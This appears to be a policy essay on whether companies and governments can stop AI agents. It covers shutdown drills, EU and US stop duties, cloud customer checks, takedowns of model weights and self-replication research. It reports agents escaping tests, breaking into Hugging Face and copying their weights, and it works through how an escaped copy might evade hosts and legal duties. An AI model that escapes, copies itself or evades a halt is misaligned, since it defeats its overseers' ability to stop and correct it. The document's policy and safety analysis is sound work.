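Suppose a company runs 1,200 agents across three data centers to pay invoices for small businesses. An auditor wants to see whether the company can stop the agents. The table shows what she might measure, with invented results.

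| What the drill measures | How the auditor measures it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | The time of each agent's last action, from the banks' records | 1,188 agents within 60 seconds |
| Share halted | Agents still sending traffic, counted on the network | 99 percent, with 12 agents running |
| Helper agents | 60 marked helpers, started before the drill | 54 stopped |
| Scheduled jobs | 20 harmless jobs timed to run after the halt | 17 cancelled |
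| Credentials | The agents' logins, tried from another machine | Most refused at once, some valid for another hour |
| Service restored | Time until customers can pay invoices by another route | 40 minutes |

For a stop duty, the number of agents still running and the time until the last one halts are more informative than the percentage halted. Suppose a company orders 1,200 agents to stop, and 1,188 halt within a minute, but nobody finds the other 12 for eight hours. The company would probably announce, correctly, that it had halted 99 percent of its agents in a minute. The 1,188 agents worked for at most 1,188 agent-minutes after the command, while the other 12 worked for 12 × 480 = 5,760 agent-minutes, almost five times as much. If each agent makes a faulty payment every ten minutes, the 12 make 576.

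The auditor counts the agents on the network because the stop tool can count only those registered with it. If a programmer started 30 agents by hand last month and never registered them, the tool will report complete success while they continue to run. The auditor should count again after ten minutes and after an hour, because the software that keeps the service running may have replaced the halted agents as if they had failed.

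Testing only some of the agents takes less work but can easily miss a fault. If 12 of the 1,200 would ignore the command and the auditor tests 100 at random, there is about a 35 percent chance that her sample includes none of them. If she tests 300, the chance falls to about 3 percent. Faults also tend to cluster, as Knight's did on one server, and even a random sample of 300 could miss a data center with only five agents. She should therefore include agents from every data center and every software version.

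The helpers and scheduled jobs have to be planted before the drill, because nobody can verify that the stop reached a helper they didn't know existed. In this drill, six helpers and three jobs kept running after the stop. The company can trace each of them and may find a single cause, such as a server that does not pass on the stop command.

Logins need a separate test because halting an agent does not cancel its passwords and access keys. Many services issue keys that remain valid for a fixed time, often an hour, even if the program that requested them has stopped. Another agent could use those keys, much as OpenAI's agents used leftover keys in July. The company could shorten the keys' lifetime to five minutes, but the server that issues them would then have to handle more traffic.

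The last row covers the safe state. During the 40 minutes, some customers may miss a payment deadline, and the company has to know which invoices were half paid when the agents stopped. A person should have to approve the restart, as with an emergency stop on a machine. The halted agents should not pick up their old tasks automatically, because if the drill had simulated a faulty agent, doing so would restart the fault.

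Companies will object to drilling on the live service, and the objection is fair. The trading rule requires firms to keep their stress tests away from live trading. But a copy of the service won't contain the forgotten server or the unregistered agents, which are the most important things to find. A reasonable compromise would be to test the full command on a copy every month and to stop one live data center at a time during a quiet hour, after moving its customers to the other two. These tests would still miss a fault that appears only when all three stop together, so the company would need at least one complete drill, ideally before it has many customers.

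### What companies publish

Product manuals usually explain how a user can interrupt an agent, but companies publish very little about whether they themselves can stop all of their agents. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the user presses the Escape key. Anthropic reported in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that new users interrupted the agent in about 5 percent of turns and experienced users in about 9 percent. These figures are good evidence that the control works for a single task and that people use it, but they don't show whether Anthropic could halt every instance at once.

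The most systematic survey is *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. Several autonomous agents had no documented way to stop them. For some business platforms, the only documented option was to stop every agent or withdraw the whole deployment, which a manager will be reluctant to do over one misbehaving agent. The survey also found no published internal safety test results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about outside safety testing for 23.

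Some of these companies may have excellent shutdown tools but see no reason to publish documents about them, and a detailed description could help an attacker. That is a reason to withhold the command's design, but publishing the date of the last drill, how long the system took to halt and how many agents were left running would help an attacker very little.

California law currently gives companies a reason to be vague about their ability to shut down their systems. If a large developer writes in its SB 53 framework that it can halt all instances within five minutes, and then takes an hour, it risks a penalty. A developer that promises only to "respond appropriately" to incidents runs no such risk, even if it has never tried to shut anything down.

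## Which copies the legal duties cover

A drill can show that a developer can stop the copies it knows about, but copies also run on other companies' machines. The three main texts on stopping AI cover different copies. Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to a high-risk system wherever its computers are. SB 1047 would have applied to copies "controlled by a developer". The AI Kill Switch Act would apply to companies that operate a system and sell access to it.

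### Six copies compared

The table shows who has a stop duty for six copies of the same model, and whether that party can stop the copy. It assumes the widest possible coverage, with a high-risk use in the EU column, a model above SB 1047's thresholds, and a developer that earns more than $500 million a year from a hosted version. "Must" means that the text requires the ability to stop the copy, but doesn't indicate when a company has to use that ability.

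| Where the copy runs | Article 14 | SB 1047 (final text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the developer's own servers | The provider must build a stop, and the deployer's staff can use it. Most tests before release are exempt. | The developer can stop it and must be able to, even in tests. | The developer can stop it and must be able to. |
| On a partner's cloud | Same as above | The developer must be able to stop it if it controls the copy, which may depend on the contract. | Whichever company operates the service and sells access must be able to stop it, if it earns enough. |
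| With a customer who licenses the model and runs it | The provider must build a stop, and the customer's staff can use it. | The customer can stop it but has no duty. The developer probably has none either. | The customer can stop it but usually has no duty. The developer's duty is unclear. |
| In a modified version of a downloaded open-weight model | Whoever made the high-risk system can stop it and must build the means. | The modifier can stop it but has a duty only after very expensive fine-tuning. | The modifier can stop it but has a duty only if it sells access and earns enough. The original developer's duty is unclear. |
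| With someone who stole the weights | The thief can stop it and, in theory, must build a stop. | The thief can stop it but has no duty. The developer can't and has none. | The thief can stop it but almost certainly has no duty. The developer can't, and its duty is unclear. |
| On machines to which an agent copied itself without permission | Nobody has a duty. | Nobody has a duty to stop it. | The developer can't stop it, and its duty is unclear. |

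### How a company becomes a provider in the EU

The provider of a bank's loan agent must give the bank's staff a working stop, whether the agent runs on the bank's own server, on rented computers in Frankfurt or on the developer's machines in Oregon. Moving the system abroad doesn't remove this duty, because Article 2 of the AI Act also covers foreign providers and deployers if people in the EU use the system's output. A recruitment agency in Boston that uses AI to rank applicants for an employer in Lyon is therefore a deployer under the Act.

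Duties also pass to whoever takes over a system. If the bank sells its loan business and the buyer keeps using the agent, the buyer becomes the deployer and has to appoint its own overseers. A developer can also be a deployer. A company in Dublin that ranks its job applicants with a system it developed has both sets of duties, even if it has never sold the system.

A company can also take on the provider's duties for a system that somebody else made. European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways in which this happens:

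- The company puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system, such as a general-purpose assistant, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose.

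Suppose a staffing agency buys a tool for ranking applicants. The vendor assumed that a recruiter would read every ranking before anyone heard the result, so the stop button only ends the ranking run. The agency then connects the tool to its email system, which sends low-scoring applicants a rejection within seconds. The button no longer leads to a safe state, because the rejections have gone out by the time a recruiter presses it. This is very probably a substantial modification, which makes the agency the provider. It then has to design a stop that works with the new setup, for instance by holding every rejection for a day.

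The vendor is then no longer the provider of the agency's version, though it remains responsible for the versions its other customers use. It must still help the agency. Since the 2026 Omnibus, Article 25 has specified that this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing, where relevant.

A vendor can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The vendor of the ranking tool can't do this, because its tool was high-risk from the start, but the vendor of an office assistant can. If the furniture maker broke that vendor's terms by turning the assistant into a hiring tool, the furniture maker would have to build and test the stop without the vendor's help.

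The law is less clear about what happens when a company replaces the model inside a system with a newer one. The new model might start more helper agents, which the old stop command doesn't reach. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that the AI Office is still preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on how responsibility passes along the chain of suppliers.

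The EU has a separate test for companies that modify a general-purpose model instead of a finished system. As CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains, the modifier becomes a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and then only for its own modification. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) gives the rule of thumb that a modification is significant if it takes a third of the computing used for the original training. Few fine-tuners come near this threshold. Those that reach it still have no duty to provide a stop function, because the Act's chapter on general-purpose models doesn't contain one. That duty arises only when somebody builds a high-risk system around the model.

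### What the open-source exemption covers

The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licenses unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to its transparency rules for things like chatbots and deepfakes. The stop requirement in Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, so the exemption never removes it. A company that gives away an open-source program for ranking applicants has to build the same kind of stop as a competitor that charges for its program.

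Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) describes three narrower exemptions, one of which concerns suppliers. Companies that supply parts of a high-risk system must agree in writing with its provider on the information and technical help they will give. People who publish free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. If a hiring tool uses a free logging library and an open-weight model, the model's developer needs a written agreement with the toolmaker, but the library's author doesn't. The Act doesn't specify how a developer that lets anyone download its weights would reach an agreement with each toolmaker, though the license terms might serve as one.

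The other two exemptions are for developers of general-purpose models, who need not write certain technical documents or, if they are outside the EU, appoint a representative there. Under *Recital 104* of the Act, the documentation exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, which are the models a shutdown law would mostly cover. The license also has to be genuinely open. Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you* notes that a license doesn't qualify if it allows only research use or requires a separate license above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 3 license requires a separate license for companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

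"Placing on the market" requires a commercial activity, so a student who publishes a ranking program as a hobby has probably not done so. An employer that downloads the program and uses it to rank job applicants is a deployer and must supervise it, but the Act doesn't clearly make anyone responsible for building in a stop button. If the employer adapts the program and runs it under its own name, the employer is probably the provider.

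### Copies without a deployer

Article 14 depends on there being a deployer, because the provider must give someone the means to stop the system. The Act defines a deployer as a person or body that uses a system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who runs a downloaded model at home for fun is therefore not a deployer.

The EU AI Act's duties can apply to people who steal a model's weights or use stolen ones. If a recruitment firm bought stolen weights and built a ranking tool on them, it would be both provider and deployer and would have to include a stop button, though a criminal is unlikely to comply. Stolen weights are more likely to be used for cyberattacks, which are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14, which requires the stop button, wouldn't apply even if the thief were identified.

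An agent that has copied itself to other people's machines has no deployer, because the owners of the machines don't know it is there and the developer isn't using it. A recall wouldn't fit either, since it covers only systems that the provider has made available to deployers. If the agent escaped from a test before release, the testing exemption probably applies as well. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as temporary tests of a system for its intended purpose, which hardly describes an escape.

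Providers of models with systemic risk must still protect them with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Ordinary criminal law covers anyone who deliberately releases an agent, and the owner of an infected computer can switch it off if they notice the infection. None of this requires anyone to find and shut down the copy.

### Rented computers and hosted models

The American texts depend on two words that they don't define: "controlled" in SB 1047 and "operates" in the AI Kill Switch Act. Rented hardware is the easiest test of both. If a developer rents 5,000 servers and runs its model on them, it can end every instance from its own account, so it controls the copies in any normal sense. It also operates the service, just as a restaurant that rents its premises still operates the restaurant. (SB 1047 would have given large cloud companies a shutdown duty of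 their own as well.)

It is harder to say whether the duty covers copies that a cloud company runs itself and sells access to under its own contracts. Under SB 1047, the developer's duty would have depended on what it could do about those copies. A developer that had the technical means to withdraw the model from the cloud within minutes would clearly control them. If it could only ask the cloud company to withdraw the model, its control would be doubtful, and so would its ability to shut down "promptly".

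Under the federal bill, the cloud company operates the model and offers it to others, so it has its own duty if it earned at least $500 million from the model in the previous year. If it earned $400 million while the developer earned $5 billion from its own service, only the developer has a duty. The U.S. House of Representatives text requires the developer to be able to stop "inference of a covered technology of such covered entity". That could mean every instance of the developer's technology, or only the instances the developer operates. On the wider reading, the developer needs a clause in its cloud contract, and probably a technical connection, that lets it stop the cloud company's instances too.

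The same phrase affects unreleased models. The bill defines a covered system only by the computing used to develop it, although Broadband Breakfast understands the bill to cover only systems that a company offers to others. A company covered because of its main product would arguably also need to be able to stop an unreleased successor, including while it is being tested, even though an incident during a structured test couldn't trigger an order.

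### Licenses that a developer can revoke

Some customers won't send their data to anyone else's servers. A defense supplier, for example, might run a licensed model in its own building, on computers with no internet connection. The license might let the developer end the arrangement with 30 days' notice.

The developer arguably controls this copy, because it has the legal right to decide whether the supplier may keep using it. Lawyers use "control" in a similar way when they say that a parent company controls its subsidiary. On that reading, SB 1047 would have required the developer to be able to shut the copy down promptly, and a letter with a 30-day deadline wouldn't count as prompt. The developer would have had to add a mechanism such as a key that expires every morning unless somebody renews it. The supplier might refuse that, since a lost key would stop its work.

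In SB 1047, "control" is better read as practical power over the copy. The bill paired the word with a "capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", which suggests something an engineer can do. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* interprets the word this way for released weights, but it doesn't cover private licenses and isn't law.

This reading discourages developers from building in the expiring key, because a developer that does so controls the copy and has to keep the key working, while one that leaves it out has no such duty. Other parts of SB 1047 would have reduced this problem by requiring developers to take reasonable care that even copies outside their control did not cause a critical harm. A court might have asked why a developer had sold a very dangerous model without any means of withdrawing it.

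The federal bill would not usually cover the supplier, which operates the model but does not sell access to it. The developer's position again depends on what the bill means by a technology "of" a company. The rules on emergency orders require the company to notify "each operator or user" of the technology, so the drafters evidently expected that someone other than the covered company might be operating it. That doesn't settle whether the company must be able to stop those operators or only tell them about the order.

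### Weights outside the company

SB 1047's final text left downloaded copies out of the original developer's duty and bound the people who modified them only after very expensive fine-tuning. The federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets no threshold for fine-tuning, and its coverage depends on revenue. A company might download a model that cost $200 million to train, fine-tune it for $2 million and earn $600 million a year selling access. Under SB 1047 it would have had no duties as a developer, because it spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning. Under the federal bill it would probably need all four abilities, because the system's development took more than $100 million of computing, even though another company paid for most of it. The federal approach makes more sense here, because the company that runs the service is the one that can stop it.

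The duty makes less sense for a company that trained the model, publishes its weights, and earns more than $500 million from a hosted version. Read literally, the bill might require that company to be able to stop every downloaded copy, which raises again the open-source objection to the early drafts of SB 1047. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could resolve this when it updates the bill's definitions. Congress could also add "controlled by" to the bill, but then the duty would no longer cover copies that had escaped.

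SB 1047 would have required developers to protect their models against theft, including by "advanced persistent threats", meaning skilled and well-funded attackers such as foreign intelligence services. Developers would also have had to report any theft that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. The thief would have had no shutdown duty, because the bill placed that duty on whoever trained the model, and its definition of a "person" left out governments.

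The AI Kill Switch Act does not require developers to protect their models' weights. Its list of incidents includes an AI system gaining access to its own weights without permission, but not a person stealing them, so a developer wouldn't have to report the theft itself. If the thief then used the copy in an attack that caused $100 million in damage, that would probably count as an incident, because the developer did not intend the attack. The Secretary of Homeland Security could then issue an order to the developer. The developer could shut down its own service, which might not have been involved, while the stolen copy kept running.

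### The argument from lost control

If a shutdown duty covers only the copies a company controls, it stops applying to a copy once the company loses control of it. One argument against this limit is that lawmakers want shutdown duties largely because they fear companies will lose control of their models, so the duty lapses in the main case it is meant to address.

SB 1047's final text supports this argument for one of the six copies in particular, the one whose weights an agent has moved to a stranger's server. The developer would no longer have controlled that copy, so the bill's definition of full shutdown would not have covered it. The developer could have ended every instance on its own machines, left the escaped copy running and still met the definition. The wider reading of the federal bill would cover the escaped copy, but it would require the company to keep an ability it had already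 lost, and a fine from the Secretary could hardly restore it.

However, the argument uses "control" in two senses. When people worry about losing control of AI, they usually mean that a system stops doing what its developer wants. SB 1047 used the word to mean power over a copy. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face against the company's wishes, but OpenAI could still end the tests that produced them. SB 1047's duty therefore covers a disobedient agent on the developer's own servers.

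The same is true of an agent that has moved only part of itself. If the agent's loop runs on a stranger's computer but relies on the developer's servers for each step, the developer can stop it by refusing its requests, if it can identify them. The argument from lost control applies fully only when the weights themselves have left the developer's servers. Representative Ted Lieu made a related point in a CNBC interview in August, saying that "advanced closed-weight models", whose weights the companies still hold, were already carrying out unauthorized hacks (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026).

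Supporters of a stop duty can also reply that its purpose is to prevent copies from spreading, so it should not be faulted for being useless once they have spread. In a statement from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Representative Moran, the bill's Republican sponsor, talks about making sure that humans "keep the capability to control the technology we build".

The strength of this reply depends on how quickly the developer can stop the transfer. At 400 megabytes per second, an agent would take about 42 minutes to send one terabyte of model weights to an outside server. If the developer notices after 15 minutes and halts the agent 10 minutes later, the server has about 60 percent of the file, which is probably useless on its own. If the halt takes an hour, the server has a complete copy and the stop duty no longer helps.

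OpenAI's new targets allow up to an hour between an alert and a pause, which would be too slow in this example. The company could gain time by limiting how fast its research computers can send data out. At 40 megabytes per second, the same transfer would take almost seven hours. A developer that wants to stop a system before copies spread therefore has to design the network and the stop mechanism together.

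SB 1047 fits the reply best of the three texts. It required developers to have a shutdown capability and cybersecurity protections for the model before training began, so a developer that lost its weights through carelessness would have broken the law. Before using a model for anything beyond training and evaluation, the developer also had to take reasonable care that people could trace actions back to the model or derivative that took them. That would have helped with copies outside the developer's control, because someone has to identify a copy before stopping it.

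Article 14 only partly supports the reply. A stop designed before the sale is early enough for a hiring tool, but not for an agent that escapes during development.

The federal bill mostly applies late, because the duty doesn't begin until a company has enough revenue and officials can't order a shutdown until there has been an incident. Its main strength is that a system's unauthorized access to its own weights already counts as an incident, unless it happens in a structured test. An official could therefore order a shutdown while the weights were still on the company's disks. But the company has 15 days to report the incident, while the agent in the example above needs 42 minutes.

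## Stopping copies through hosts and computing providers

A copy of an AI system outside its developer's control still runs on a computer that someone owns. A law can therefore require companies that rent out computers to shut down such a copy by closing the account it runs in, and require websites that distribute model weights to make new copies harder to get. SB 1047 would have put a duty on the operators of the largest computing clusters, but it would not have covered most escaped copies.

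### The cluster duty in SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a computing cluster as a set of machines that could be used to train AI, had data center connections faster than 100 gigabits per second, and could theoretically perform at least 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of them to meet the definition. The chip is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, and the bill didn't specify which speed counts, so 50,000 might have been enough. Only a few companies had clusters of that size in 2024.

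The operator needed written policies for any customer who used enough computing to train a covered model. Under these policies, it had to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose, means of payment, email address and telephone number
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
- check the information again before each further use by a repeat customer
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer logged in, with dates and times
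- keep records for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request
- be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources used to train or operate models under the customer's control

Under the June 2024 draft, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analyzed, operators only had to be able to shut down resources used to train a covered model. The final text added resources used to run models, widening the operator's duty while legislators were narrowing the developer's.

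The wider duty would have been most useful against an agent that had taken over its own developer's systems, as OpenAI's agents partly did in July 2026. If the developer rents its cluster, the cloud company can turn off the machines from outside, using controls that the agent probably can't reach.

The bill did not specify when an operator had to use this ability, and operators, unlike developers, did not have to write down conditions for a shutdown. The fines for operators were also small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for a later one, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. At about $30,000 per chip, a first fine would have been less than the price of two of the operator's 100,000 chips.

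### One agent on three kinds of machine

Suppose an agent has copied its weights, a one-terabyte file, out of its developer's network. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the copy needs at least 13 of them to run. The agent rents two eight-chip servers from a large cloud company and pays with a stolen credit card.

The cloud company operates a cluster above the threshold, but it would not have had to ask who this customer was, because the customer is far too small to trigger that duty. In a week, 16 chips perform at most about 10^22 operations, a ten-thousandth of the 10^26 it takes to train a covered model. The company could still close the account, as cloud companies routinely do when accounts break their terms, but somebody would have to notice the copy first, and the bill did not require operators to look for one.

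In the second case, the agent uses a smaller model that fits on one chip and runs it on twenty small servers rented from five hosting companies in different countries. None of the five operates a large cluster, so none has a duty under the bill. All five have to act at about the same time to stop the copies, because any copy still running can rent replacements. If each company has an 80 percent chance of acting within a day, the chance that all five do is about 33 percent.

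Finally, the copy might run on a private workstation in someone's home, with no hosting company that the law could require to stop it. An internet provider could cut the connection, which would protect other people's computers but leave the copy running. To stop it, the owner would have to switch the machine off, or the police would have to find it and get a warrant.

The cluster duty was originally meant to detect somebody training a huge model in secret, and it was a reasonable way to do that. Running a copy takes so much less computing that it will fall below any threshold based on training.

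### Federal proposals on cloud customers

A rule that applied to cloud customers of any size would reach more of these copies. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security published the proposal as *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). By then, President Biden's 2023 order on AI had given the rules a second purpose.

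According to *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024), a summary by the law firm DWT, the proposed rule would have required cloud companies to run a customer identification program, take responsibility for their foreign resellers, and report any transaction with a foreigner that could result in a large AI model useful for cyberattacks. The reporting duty covered only training, but the identification duty might have kept an agent from renting some of the twenty small servers, because the agent would have needed a convincing identity to rent from an American company or its reseller.

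The main objection concerned privacy. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy* that companies would have had to demand documents from Americans too, to find out which customers were foreign. The group supported the rule's aim but argued that the reports would have made companies disclose customer data that federal law forbids them to hand over without a subpoena or other legal process.

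The Department of Commerce has apparently never finished the rule, which AGORA's database lists as proposed but not final under the title *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and, in an order that CustomsMobile reprints, told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions based on it that conflicted with his policy. The revocation removed the basis for the training reports, but the identification program rests on Trump's own 2021 order, so the department could still complete that part.

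Since then, federal officials have approached cloud computing mainly through export controls aimed at China. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register lets certain chips go to China only if the recipient screens customers for unauthorized remote access. In June, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), an Indian news agency report.

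A much stronger rule took effect on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to any data center that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other listed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100 chips, less than a hundredth the size of SB 1047's clusters. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a license.

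The checks on customers are also stricter than SB 1047's. If a data center refuses to provide information about its customers, the supplier is presumed to know of a prohibited use, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) advises operators that they may need to know their customers' customers. But these checks are designed to find ownership in the listed countries. An escaped agent that rents 16 chips in the name of an invented Delaware company would fall below the threshold and show no ownership in those countries.

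| | SB 1047's cluster duty | 2024 cloud proposal | November 2026 export rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must check customers | Operators of clusters with at least 10^20 operations per second | American cloud companies, including for their foreign resellers | Chip suppliers and foreign data centers |
| Which customers matter | Those using enough computing to train a covered model | Foreign customers | Companies tied to China, Macau or other listed countries |
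| Must the provider be able to shut down a customer's models? | Yes | No | No |
| Status on 4 December 2026 | Vetoed | Proposed, apparently never finished | In force, open for comment until 19 January 2027 |

The November rule may face a legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also removes an export control on the weights of advanced models. The Biden administration introduced that control in January 2025, but the government never enforced it.

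### Taking down hosted weights

Sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model's download page. Bengio and colleagues consider this a significant barrier to casual misuse, because many people who want a harmful model won't search for long. They add that determined users can still get the model if somebody has stored it or uploaded it elsewhere.

A faster takedown leaves fewer copies in circulation. If people download a model 2,000 times a day, removing it after five days leaves about 10,000 copies, while removing it after an hour leaves about 80. But evidence that a model is dangerous usually takes longer than an hour to appear, and anyone with a copy can upload it again under another name.

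In 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week somebody shared them through BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. Meta had a download script removed from GitHub, but no single site held the files, so no takedown request could remove them all. Where a model's license allows copying, even the original host may keep a duplicate. After the company Runway deleted its page for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, users could still download the model from another page there.

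None of the main stop mandates applies to sites that host copies of models. The European Commission's power to have a general-purpose model withdrawn applies to the model's provider, who could take down its own page but not copies posted by others. Requiring hosts to remove a model within hours of an official notice would cost little and help most in the first days after a release.

### How well models copy themselves

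Escaped copies matter more if AI agents can make them without human help. *RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, divided self-replication into obtaining money and computers, obtaining the model's weights, installing a copy, and keeping it running. The researchers tested five leading models on 20 groups of tasks. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded more than half the time in 15 groups, but in only nine on the hardest versions of the tasks.

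The researchers concluded that these models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating on their own. The models could rent cloud servers, but they struggled to pass identity checks and set up lasting copies. This is some of the best evidence for customer identification, because the checks stopped agents that could do much of the rest of the task. The checks may not remain effective, since an agent can use a stolen identity or pay a person to pass them.

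The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gave a success rate of about 60 percent on its self-replication tests, up from 5 percent in 2023. The tests took place in simplified environments, and the institute doubted that the models would succeed in real conditions. Newer models have since appeared, and in 2026 agents broke out of test environments and used stolen credentials on real networks. Replication requires some of the same skills, but breaking into a computer is much easier than running a large model there unnoticed.

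An agent built on an open-weight model does not have to steal its weights to copy itself. In 2024, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, started a separate working copy of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials, respectively. The task was much easier than escaping from a developer's servers because the weights were already on the machine, as they are for any agent that runs on a downloaded model.

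People could also copy closed models by stealing their weights. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights, but they cited research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. They judged that some necessary security improvements would take years.

### The gap between open and closed models

The research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. In February, Bengio and colleagues had put the gap at less than a year. Both estimates rely on benchmarks of general ability, so the gap for a particular dangerous skill could be longer or shorter.

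If downloadable models soon match closed ones, a stop duty can contain a new ability only briefly. Suppose a closed model released in March is the first that can break into hospital networks without help, and downloadable models catch up around July. Until then, stopping the closed model would end the threat. Afterward, an attacker could do much the same with a downloaded model, and a shutdown order to the first developer would mostly affect its law-abiding customers. Officials considering an order in August would have to check whether the ability was still scarce.

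The gap would widen if developers stopped publishing their best models, but American law could only partly achieve this. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, most leading American models are closed, while many of the best Chinese models are open and American companies use them. In July, the White House was reportedly considering a ban on open-weight Chinese models. A ban could keep large companies from using them, but it would face the same problem as a takedown, because the files are already on many computers.

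For now, hardware limits who can run the largest open-weight models more than the law does. These models need several expensive chips, so most people who run them rent machines. Hosting companies can therefore help stop copies that no developer can recall. But smaller models keep improving, and a capability that needs 16 rented chips this year may run on a workstation in a few years.

### The dispute over open release

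Opponents of SB 1047 argued in 2024 that a stop duty would discourage companies from publishing model weights. Limiting the duty to copies a company controls removes most of that deterrent, but it also lets the company escape the duty for its most widely used model by publishing it. The dispute is therefore largely about whether society should accept copies that nobody can recall.

More than 50 companies argued that open-weight models give businesses more access to AI and promote competition, in an open letter that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared on 24 July 2026. They did not ask for every model to be open, and envisaged cheaper, specialized models for most work. Nvidia has a commercial interest because it sells chips to the people who run such models, but the argument doesn't depend on that interest. Bengio and colleagues also say that open-weight models let users keep sensitive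 data on their own machines and let poorer institutions do research they could not otherwise afford.

The letter also made a defensive argument, which the events of 2026 support. According to the newsletter The SGNL (2026), Hugging Face's security team used open-source models to investigate the July break-in. The June export order, by contrast, had cut network defenders off from Mythos 5. Because nobody can take away a downloaded model, open-weight models are hard to stop but also dependable for defenders in a crisis.

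The Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored SB 1047, replies that attackers benefit more. Its example is a deadly pathogen. An AI model might help scientists develop a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready. The example is persuasive for biology, where a defense has to reach millions of people. The attackers' advantage is less clear in software, where a defender who finds a flaw first can often repair it within days. Bengio and colleagues consider the overall balance between attack and defense uncertain.

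If no one can recall a model, the last chance to stop it is before publication. Bengio and colleagues argue that developers should evaluate open-weight models more thoroughly than closed ones, because attackers can retrain them and remove their safeguards. Developers could give outside auditors full access before release and give the model to gradually larger groups. One proposed test is marginal risk, meaning how much a release adds to the danger from existing models and tools. This test favors openness when similar models are available, but increases that look minor to each developer add up. If each of ten releases raises the risk of an attack by 5 percent, the total risk rises by about 63 percent.

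Federal policy leaves such checks to the companies. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* reports that an executive order of June 2026 rules out mandatory approval of AI models before release, though a president can change an executive order at any time. The FRONTIER Act would let the government suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". That power could keep dangerous weights off the internet if the government used it before they were published, but a day later it could achieve very little. California's proposal for independent testing from training to deployment would come early enough to help, provided that the tests cover what the model can do once its safeguards are removed.

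### When no host will stop a copy

Governments have sometimes removed unwanted software from private computers. In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX, a program used by hackers linked to the Chinese government, from about 4,200 American computers. The FBI had court warrants and used a self-delete command that French investigators had found in PlugX. An AI copy would have no such command unless somebody had built one in, and an agent might notice the operation and move to other computers. Still, remote deletion under a warrant is probably the most realistic way to deal with a few hundred copies whose hosts cannot or will not act.

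In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Michael Vermeer of the research organization RAND considered a much worse case, in which copies have spread around the world and resist removal. He examined releasing specialized AI programs to hunt down or crowd out the copies, shutting down the global internet, and detonating nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. He found serious problems with all three options and concluded that governments could not count on any of them.

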